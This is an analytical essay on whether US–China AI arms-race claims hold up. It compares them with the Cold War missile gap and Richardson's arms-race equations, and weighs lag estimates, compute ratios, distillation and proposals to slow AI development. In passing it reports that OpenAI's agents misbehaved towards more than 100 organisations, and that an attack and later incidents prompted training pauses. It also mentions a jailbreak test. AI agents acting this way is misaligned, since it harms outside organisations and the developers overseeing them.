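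To fill the gap in their evidence, analysts based their forecast partly on how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. They calculated that it would need 400 to 500 on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Most of the agencies doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for so many, and expected them to want a smaller force that could still deter an attack or strike first. They also reasoned that there could be deployed missiles they had not found. This was fair while they could not see most of the country, but it meant that finding nothing could never lower the estimate. In fact, as they concluded later, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model.

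Soviet boasting made the estimates worse. In 1961 the US Air Force still defended its higher estimate of Soviet ICBMs partly by arguing that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial force. But a state with few missiles may also act aggressively to hide its weakness.

People also made mistakes in the public debate. According to the CIA review, they compared estimates of what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build, so they were comparing a worst case with a budget. The unit also changed from missiles to launchers, which are the better measure of how many missiles a country can fire at once. The forecast of 500 was a count of missiles, and the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) credits two estimates of late 1959 with first giving priority to launchers.

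While the agencies were correcting their estimates, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack and spent more on science education. Bird and Bird attribute these programmes to the apparent success of the Soviet ICBM and Sputnik, and Stoertz thought the estimates had added to the alarm but not caused it. Some of the weapons would therefore probably have gone ahead even if the forecasts had been accurate. But the corrected estimate, which showed that the gap favoured the United States, came too late for those first decisions, and officials could use it to reconsider arms purchases only in 1962 and 1963.

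### Seven months behind

Most of the leading Chinese AI models are free to download, so researchers can test them. But it is difficult to turn the results into a single measure of how far ahead or behind the models are.

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models in months. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model released by then, finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, and counts the months between the two dates. It treats scores within one point as equal. On this measure, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average up to December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

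One of the shortest lags, about four months, came in July 2025, when Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. That beat the 144.0 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March but not the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April. Such scores are imprecise, however, and Epoch's range for the Qwen3 model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. A score at the top of that range would have beaten o3, while one at the bottom would have been roughly level with OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

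The average also doesn't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed the eight-month-old o3, so the lag had grown beyond its average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a later estimate of six and a half months.

### A gap of 2.7%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, uses the figure to argue that American anxiety about China has a real basis.

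The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

That percentage means very little because these ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the predicted votes would be the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The 39-point difference is meaningful because it determines each model's predicted chance of winning a vote. Under the standard chess formula, the leading American model's chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%.

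Stanford's figures also allow a rough conversion into months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap between the two models, a difference of 2.7%, is a lag of about five months. The percentage compares their scores on one day, while the lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present score. A small difference in scores can therefore mean a lag of months if models improve quickly, or of years if they improve slowly.

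Converting a gap in scores into a gap in months is only approximate, because scores jump when new models are released. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months. But Epoch AI also found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of 8 points and an average of only four months.

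The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But the earlier figures are differences in benchmark results and the later one is a ratio of Arena ratings, so they can't be compared. Arena ratings alone still show a large change. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, which implies that GPT-4 would have won at least about 85% of votes between the two.

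Most of that narrowing had happened by February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model. The gap grew to 39 points over the following year. The trend therefore depends on the starting date. China has gained ground since 2023 but lost some since February 2025.

Arena has other weaknesses. Voters may not notice that one model is much better at difficult work if both give pleasant answers to ordinary questions. Stanford HAI cites research arguing that companies can try out several versions of a model before listing one, and that training on Arena-style data raises a model's rating, so a high rating may partly reflect preparation for this test.

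### Who runs the tests, and when

Developers' own results are less reliable still, because developers choose which ones to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The same results can show a Chinese lead, near equality or a clear deficit, depending on which American model K3 is compared with. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

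Government evaluations can remove some of this freedom. An agency such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can run Chinese and American models itself, under the same conditions and on questions that no developer has seen. But anyone testing an arms-race argument has to check what the agency measured. The Center's jailbreak test of DeepSeek's R1-0528, for example, does not measure how far behind the model's abilities are. An American agency also has a stake in the result, so it should publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

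Tests of released models miss the models that companies keep to themselves. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equal one in September and releases it at once. The lag by release date is four months, but the Chinese company was eight months behind. Equal delays on both sides would cancel out, so only the difference matters. ChinaTalk's author puts that difference at about two months, which would raise Epoch's average lag to nine months. This is a personal estimate, and firmer figures would need dates from the companies.

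This flaw matters most when measuring the effect of a slowdown. If American companies agreed to delay every new model by three months for safety tests, their lead by release date would at first shrink by three months, even if their lead inside the laboratory stayed the same. Critics could then cite the shrinking lead as proof that caution was helping China. Epoch's calculation also leaves out models that are never released, such as the one whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026.

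### Nine to one or sixteen to one

Computing power, or compute, is an input to AI development, so it indicates where each side is heading more than where it stands now. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in compute at about 9 to 1. IFP, a research organisation in Washington, estimates it at roughly 16 to 1, according to ChinaTalk.

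The estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Parrack's ratio is between the two countries, while IFP's is between the top American developers and the Chinese ones, including the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Both could be right if the leading American developers control a larger share of their country's compute than Chinese developers do of theirs. This distinction is easy to miss, and 80,000 Hours, for example, presents 16 to 1 as the ratio between the countries.

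The compute ratio depends on which actors are compared. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and this ratio would fall if China pooled its companies' chips in one project. The ratio also depends on what the chips are used for. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches that amount, they have 8.5 and 0.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, a ratio of 17 to 1.

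According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Chinese executives at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 estimated that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's.

None of these ratios translates directly into a lead. IFP calculates from the historical relation between compute and capability that a 16-to-1 compute advantage should put American developers about 13 months ahead. The measured lag is about half that, and ChinaTalk attributes the difference largely to what Chinese developers learn from American models. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because researchers cannot do all of their work in parallel.

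The missile gap shows that relying too heavily on inputs can mislead. In 1960 the US intelligence agencies agreed that Soviet industry could produce hundreds of ICBMs. They may well have been right, but Soviet leaders chose not to. Compute similarly limits what AI systems a country can build, but anyone testing an arms-race argument still has to look at what the country has built.

### How large a lead is enough

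Better measurements will not settle the argument if nobody has said what size of gap would matter. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States cannot lose the AI arms race. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks called the lead "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts". Bessent treats the lead as large and Sacks treats it as alarmingly small, but both want to extend it.

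Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, ran into the same problem in Washington, where several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how far would be far enough, none had a clear answer. She concluded that the implicit answer was always "the larger, the better". Anthropic comes closest to an exception, with its goal of a 12 to 24 month lead for the United States by 2028, but it has not said that it would support slowing down once the country reached that goal.

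Qian thinks the question stays open because people consider other Chinese strengths as well as benchmarks, and so feel that China is catching up even when its models remain months behind. She argues that most of these strengths are misread or have little to do with frontier models, though her argument is stronger for some strengths than for others.

On talent, Qian cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies also pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute to offer. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but everyone in the sample had already moved to the United States, so the sample doesn't show how many people now choose not to come. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89%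 since 2017, and 80,000 Hours finds that more and more of China's top researchers stay in China to work. Qian's claim that talent flows only towards America is therefore too strong. Her narrower conclusion that talent would not change the frontier during a slowdown of a year or so still holds, because companies would mostly rely on the people they already have.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that China has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The per-person figure is irrelevant because a data centre needs spare power at its site, whatever the country's population. Her better argument is that power is useless for AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. The speakers in Beijing agreed, naming limited computing capacity and American export controls as their main obstacles. This argument holds while chips remain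 scarce in China, but cheap power would matter a good deal if the controls failed or Chinese manufacturers learned to make equivalent chips.

Qian doubts that surveillance and a closed internet give China an advantage in data, because developers in both countries first train their models on much the same, mostly Western, web pages. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms rarely share their data. Developers also rely less on raw text than they used to. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the first stage of training took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. The later stages need specialised data, which Chinese companies still buy from outside suppliers. Qian's argument works for general language models but is weaker for surveillance or robotics, where data from cameras and factories could be exactly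 what a developer needs.

The best reply to Qian accepts her facts but questions how she measures a lead. She asks whether each strength affects progress at the frontier, but people who fear China may be worried about something else. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster, defines a lead as the set of tasks that a given user can do with one country's AI and not with the other's. By that definition, both countries lead. For example, someone who needs high performance on their own computers without asking the developer's permission may find that only a Chinese model is suitable. Gul (2026) makes a related point about resilience in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. He counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies, so judging China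 by its best model on a given day may understate what the country can do.

This reply is strong against anyone who treats Epoch's seven-month figure as a complete measure of the gap, but it adds little to the argument against slowing down. If China's strengths are cheap models, wide adoption and many competitors, speeding up frontier development in the United States is an odd way to counter them. Parrack defines pacing as slowing research while continuing to put existing AI to use, so the United States could still compete on adoption during such a slowdown.

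The missile analysts worried that the rival had something nobody had seen, and the same is possible in AI. Public benchmarks cannot rule out a secret Chinese model, but they make a large hidden lead less likely because Chinese companies compete by releasing what they have. Those companies' own leaders also describe themselves as behind. At the Beijing conference, Justin Lin of Alibaba put Chinese companies' chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening, while Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought Chinese companies could realistically catch up in three to five years.

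### What to decide before measuring

With so many measures available, almost anyone can find one that supports the view they started with. A tester can prevent this by making three choices before looking at the results.

The capability to measure should be the one that could cause the harm the argument predicts. Someone who fears Chinese cyberattacks should compare how well models find and exploit software flaws. ChinaTalk judges that China is closest in coding, so a general index may overstate how far behind China is for this purpose. Someone who fears AI-driven drones should count those that armed forces have in service.

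The date of a comparison matters because rankings change within weeks. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's list in July 2026 and ninth by September, after American companies had released newer models. Measuring at fixed intervals prevents anyone from choosing the month that best supports their argument. The tester should also state whether a model's date is when the company finished it or released it.

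The choice people most often leave out is how large a gap would change the decision. For example, a government might be considering a six-month slowdown and assume that China's speed would not change. It would finish one month ahead if the lag is seven months, which is Epoch's average. It would finish two months behind on the shortest lag of four months, and three months ahead on ChinaTalk's corrected figure of nine. The government therefore has to decide beforehand which estimate to use and how far behind, if at all, it is willing to fall. It might decide, for example, to slow down if independent tests of cyber skills show a lag of more than eight months in two successive quarters.

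Without such a rule, new evidence may change the number but not the conclusion. In 1960 the Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviet Union could seriously threaten American bomber bases with about 185 ICBMs on launchers. In 1961 he cut his estimate of the Soviet force to about 50 but still judged it a serious threat to American nuclear forces.

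## Testing whether a rival responds to speed or restraint

For decades, economists and political scientists have used military spending to test the response claim, that a rival will carry on regardless. They have mostly used a pair of equations that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, developed between the world wars.

### Richardson's equations

Let *x* and *y* be what two countries spend on arms each year. Richardson assumed that:

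change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction coefficients, *k* and *l*, measure how much each country adds to its own spending for every unit its rival spends. The fatigue coefficients, *a* and *b*, measure how strongly the burden of a country's own spending holds it back. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances and ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival. These terms can be negative if relations are friendly.

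Suppose that both countries spend 20, that *a* and *b* are 0.4, *k* and *l* are 0.2, and *g* and *h* are 10. In the first year each country adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 + 10 = 6 and reaches 26. It adds 4.8 in the second year and 3.84 in the third, and its spending eventually levels off at 50. If *k* and *l* are 0.5 instead, each country adds 12, then 13.2, then 14.5, and the increases keep growing.

Spending settles when *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning fatigue outweighs reaction. In the stable example, *ab* is 0.16 and *kl* is 0.04, while in the runaway example *kl* is 0.25. An unstable pair can also run away downwards, into disarmament, if spending starts low and there is enough goodwill.

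A rival that ignores the first country's spending has an *l* of zero. If *l* is 0.2, as in the stable example, and the first country cuts its spending from 50 to 30 and keeps it there, the rival's spending falls from 50 to 40, half as large a cut. It settles at 40 because 0.2 × 30 + 10 = 0.4*y*. But a positive *l* also means that the rival raises its spending when the first country does. The equations use the same coefficient for increases and cuts, although a real rival might match only the increases.

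### What the regressions found

Researchers estimate these coefficients by regression, which finds the values that best fit the data. Richardson fitted his equations to the budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War. Caruso and Xiang, in *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending*, judge that the model predicted the arms race of 1909 to 1914 well. However, Richardson had only four yearly changes to fit, and many other explanations would fit a steady rise over five years.

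The evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other's military spending is weaker than one might expect. Williams and McGinnis (1992), whose study Caruso and Xiang review, attributed increases in both defence budgets to "a shared dynamic structure of the rivalry system". That is different from one country responding to the other's last budget. If each government forecasts what the other will do next, both will change their budgets at the same time, and a regression that tests for a response a year later will miss the reaction.

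The Soviet figures were also poor. Moscow did not publish its true military budget, so the CIA estimated what Soviet forces would have cost at American prices. The economist Franklyn Holzman pointed out that a pay rise for American soldiers therefore raised the estimate of Soviet spending too. A researcher could mistake that increase for a Soviet reaction.

Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, summed up the response claim in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." American military spending had fallen by about a third in real terms after its peak in 1968, while Soviet spending, according to the CIA, kept growing. This episode is better evidence than most, since the United States cut spending mainly because it was leaving Vietnam, not in response to Soviet actions. But in 1983 the CIA revised its estimates and concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly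 grown since 1976. They had probably levelled off by the time Brown spoke, though perhaps because of economic trouble rather than American restraint.

India and Pakistan give clearer signs of a reaction. The economists Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found that the two countries' budgets fitted Richardson's equations reasonably well and tended towards a stable balance. They found little sign of this pattern between Greece and Turkey, but Kollias and Paleologou (2002) concluded that the Greek–Turkish rivalry did lead to an arms race between 1950 and 1999. Given this disagreement, the result for Greece and Turkey probably depends on which years researchers include and how they measure spending.

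When an event affects both countries, their responses to it can also look like reactions to each other. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Greek arms imports rose by 118% in a year and Turkish ones by 39%. Both governments were responding to the same crisis, but in a regression that omits the crisis, each increase will look like a response to the other. From about 1980, the US Congress also kept its military aid to the two countries at a ratio of 7 to 10, so a larger US aid budget armed both at once. India also has China as a reason to arm, regardless of what Pakistan does.

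Ordinary budgeting can also make two rivals appear to respond to each other. Suppose one country spends 100 and another spends 50, and both budgets grow by 5% a year because their economies do. A regression of the smaller budget on the larger one gives a coefficient of 0.5 and a perfect fit, even if neither government responds to the other. Comparing yearly changes instead of totals removes some of this misleading correlation, as does controlling for wars and economic growth. The best evidence comes from changes in one country's spending that had causes unrelated to the rival, but these are rare.

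### Two acts of restraint

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked secretly on weapons. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

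Few cases fit the claim that rivals carry on regardless as well as this one, but it doesn't show that American restraint caused the Soviet programme to grow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had thought the American renunciation was a fraud. By some accounts, American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of continuing secret work. Soviet biologists had also persuaded their leaders that the country was falling behind in genetic engineering. If Soviet officials believed the Americans were still building biological weapons, they were reacting to an imagined programme, and they might have expanded their own just as much if the American one had been real.

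In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced measures that closely matched Bush's. There was no treaty, and neither side could inspect what the other did with the warheads. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 range from about 12,000 weapons to nearly 22,000, so nobody can say exactly how many the Soviet Union withdrew, but it certainly withdrew thousands.

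Neither case had inspections, so verification can't fully explain the difference. Its absence may still have mattered, because inspections would have made cheating on the convention harder and might have convinced Soviet officials that the Americans had stopped. Hiding germs in an ordinary laboratory is also easier than secretly keeping nuclear weapons on ships whose crews know about them.

Circumstances were very different in 1991. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and both governments feared losing control of thousands of small, portable warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so weapons designed for a battle in Germany had lost most of their purpose. In Richardson's terms, *g* and *h* fell together, and both countries might have withdrawn many of these weapons anyway. The speed and content of Gorbachev's reply suggest that he was also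 reacting to Bush, but one cannot tell how much of the withdrawal was due to that reaction rather than to the shared crisis.

Two cases can't establish a rule, especially two that people remember because one went so badly and the other so well. But they do show that a rival's reaction can depend on whether it believes the restraint is real and whether it has its own reasons to stop. Both matter for AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers.

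### Would China slow down?

China could choose to slow down, but Beijing has given little sign of wanting to. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A government's first public reply is weak evidence of what it would do if a slowdown happened, but nothing in this reply suggests China would join one.

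Beijing has slowed its companies before for domestic reasons unrelated to American restraint. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out rules for generative AI. If American companies had been pausing that year, observers could easily have concluded that the pause caused the Chinese delay. That would be the same mistake as reading a domestic budget cut as a reaction to a rival.

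Chinese companies could also slow down without choosing to, because they would have less American progress to follow. This possibility hardly arose with missiles, which had no equivalent of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates the capabilities China develops from its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and training materials bought from American suppliers.

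The derived part may be large for Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire reports the White House's claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had taken from leading American laboratories. The White House has an interest in making this claim, and the claim doesn't show how good K3 would have been without those chips and data.

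### Where the 13 months come from

The Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to estimate how far behind China would be if it had no models to distil. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the 13-month lead that American developers' sixteenfold advantage in compute would imply. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio would add about 3.25 months to the lead.

IFP then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the lag that Epoch AI and others have measured. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the same conversion, since two doublings are worth 6.5 months.

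The close match is less reassuring than it looks, because ChinaTalk's author puts the true lag at about nine months, counting unreleased models. If that is right and compute alone would give the United States a 13-month lead, all forms of following together save Chinese companies only about four months. Yet the author also suspects that following is worth more than 6.5 months. That is consistent with a nine-month lag only if compute alone would give the United States a lead of more than 15 months.

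The 6.5-month figure also rests on thin evidence. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its reasoning model R1. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a result of this kind, in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. The gain was large, but the small model was far weaker than the one it learned from. A Chinese model only a few months behind the American frontier has much less to learn from each example, so its developer may gain less.

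Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the same newspaper that the gap, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation, which would make it at most about a year. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes that Chinese progress depends on American models, arguing that distilled data gives a model a good start on reasoning but is far from the main driver of that progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a position in between, arguing that distillation brings large gains in skills for which a company has not yet built its own training methods and smaller gains elsewhere.

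Fast-following includes more than distillation. ChinaTalk points out, for example, that a follower can wait for the price of specialised training data to fall. Such gains are probably real but even harder to measure than those from distillation.

Chinese companies' ingenuity with fewer chips probably does not explain much of the missing 6.5 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a new technique narrows the gap only if it helps companies with little compute much more than companies with a lot. American companies can use most published Chinese techniques too, and they can run more experiments to find their own.

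### A natural test of copying

American companies have since started to cut Chinese developers off, which makes it possible to check the estimate. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It then introduced defences that, by its own early figures, reduced the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. If distillation is worth 6.5 months and these defences hold, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year.

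By late November 2026 there were signs that they had. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported estimates that the gap of three to six months could widen to as much as nine. But the US government had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI had reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Artificial Analysis, whose index showed a wide gap between the best American and Chinese models, had also changed how it calculates its scores. These changes came too close together for anyone to credit the widening to the defences alone.

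Comparing progress in mathematics and coding could separate the effect of hidden reasoning from that of a chip shortage. Hiding a model's reasoning matters most in mathematics problems, where the visible output may be a single number. In coding, as ChinaTalk explains, a customer still sees the files a model edits and the tests it runs, and a Chinese company can train on those actions. A chip shortage should slow progress in both skills. If Chinese models fall further behind in mathematics than in coding, that would be evidence that the loss of copied reasoning matters. This difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the chip shortage would have affected both skills equally.

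### Delaying releases or cutting compute

Suppose American companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model for an extra six months before release. The table starts from a lead of 6.5 months and leaves out the time companies already hold models back. The true lead is the gap between the models each side has built, and the public lead is the gap between the models each has released.

| How closely Chinese progress follows American releases | True lead after the delay | Public lead after the delay |
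|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Half | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Entirely | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

The true lead does not shrink in any of these cases. It grows if Chinese companies rely on released models, because those models reach them later. A government that uses American models before their release would keep the true lead, but companies and hospitals that defend themselves with released models would have only the public lead. The delay would also cost the developers some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of this money would go to Chinese companies.

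The calculation leaves out theft, which could give Chinese companies a model that nobody had released. It also assumes that the delayed models would remain as useful to American researchers inside the company. A rule that restricted internal use as well would slow American research.

Cutting compute slows research. By IFP's conversion, halving American compute would reduce its ratio to the rival's from 16 to 8, and the lead from compute alone from 13 months to 9.75. How much of that lead remains after copying depends on whether copying shortens it by a fixed number of months or by a fixed share.

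| Cut in American compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | 0 months | 3.25 months |

The fixed share is more plausible when the lead is small, since a developer can't copy a capability the leader doesn't have. On that assumption, a country could give up three-quarters of its compute and keep half its lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limiting compute would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. These figures describe the lead after the change has had its full effect, which would take time. They also treat all compute alike, although a limit on pacing would probably apply only to research.

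A measured lag doesn't show how soon China would catch up if American companies stopped. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Only the backward-looking gap can be measured today, but the forward-looking gap matters in a slowdown, and it could be much longer if Chinese companies had to work out the advances themselves.

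ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to see the same problem. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One Chinese outlet reported that his reason was that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If other Chinese companies follow ByteDance, China will depend less on American progress, and any estimate from 2026 will overstate how much an American slowdown would slow China.

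### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can pace AI development without losing its advantage over China. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only how it would affect American power. He thinks the important advantage is compute, which would take China years to match, rather than the few months by which American models lead.

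His estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If a leading American developer halved its research compute, it would still be about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. It could match that counterpart's speed with less than 30% of its current research compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. By this reasoning, the United States could slow down a good deal and still extend its lead.

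Parrack also thinks that pacing might not slow developers down. Forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. That is reasonable, but one company's bad year doesn't show how much time careful developers save on average. His security argument is stronger. Frontier developers are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, and a lead means little if a rival can steal the model. Pacing would give developers time to improve their defences.

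Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its companies' compute while the United States could not. If four equal Chinese developers merged their research, they would have slightly more compute than one leading American developer. If that American developer used only half of its compute for research, it would be about two-thirds as fast as the merged Chinese developers. American companies could pool their compute too, but that would be a much bigger political step than a speed limit.

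Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. The American advantage therefore depends partly on policy. If China tripled its compute by smuggling or renting more chips, the leading American developer's compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and even a modest slowdown would let the Chinese developer go faster than the American one. Anyone who supports pacing for Parrack's reasons should care a great deal about enforcing the controls.

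The United States might also lose its lead by accident during a slowdown, because nobody can measure the lead well enough to end the slowdown in time. A developer that had kept its chips could move them back into research if it discovered that it was behind. This is decent protection if AI progress stays gradual, but much less useful if AI speeds up its own development so quickly that a few lost months can't be made up. The possibility of such rapid acceleration is also one of the main reasons for wanting to slow down.

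### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

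Their rivals kept releasing models. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August and an experimental version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash on 21 August. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

The releases are very weak evidence that rivals carry on regardless of pauses, because developers had planned and largely trained these models before the pauses began. OpenAI did not announce its first pause until 18 August, so rivals could hardly have responded to it before then. The pauses were also partial. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so Chinese companies still had new models to copy.

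The Chinese lag in November is also weak evidence that the pauses did no harm. By then the chip rules and the defences against distillation had changed, and the leading developer was Anthropic, whose own pause was narrow.

Even if a rival had stopped work completely for two weeks, Epoch's index would not have shown it. The best score on the index rises by only about half a point in two weeks, and Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

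## Testing use and results: military equipment for US police

An actor's own records can help test the use and benefit claims, even though a rival may hide the facts needed to test the gap and response claims. The fullest test of this kind comes from American policing. Police leaders and federal officials have long argued that officers need military weapons because criminals are better armed, and researchers have checked that argument against records of raids, crimes and attacks on officers.

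### The North Hollywood shootout

On 28 February 1997, two men in body armour robbed a bank in North Hollywood, Los Angeles, and fired automatic rifles at the police outside. Most officers had only pistols and shotguns, which could not pierce the armour, and some borrowed rifles from a nearby gun shop. The fight lasted about 44 minutes. The robbers wounded about a dozen officers and several bystanders before both died. The Pentagon later gave the Los Angeles police several hundred surplus M16 rifles, and supporters of heavier police weapons have cited the shootout ever since.

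The gap claim was clearly true that day, but one shootout doesn't show how often criminals outgun the police, or how much difference military weapons make when they do.

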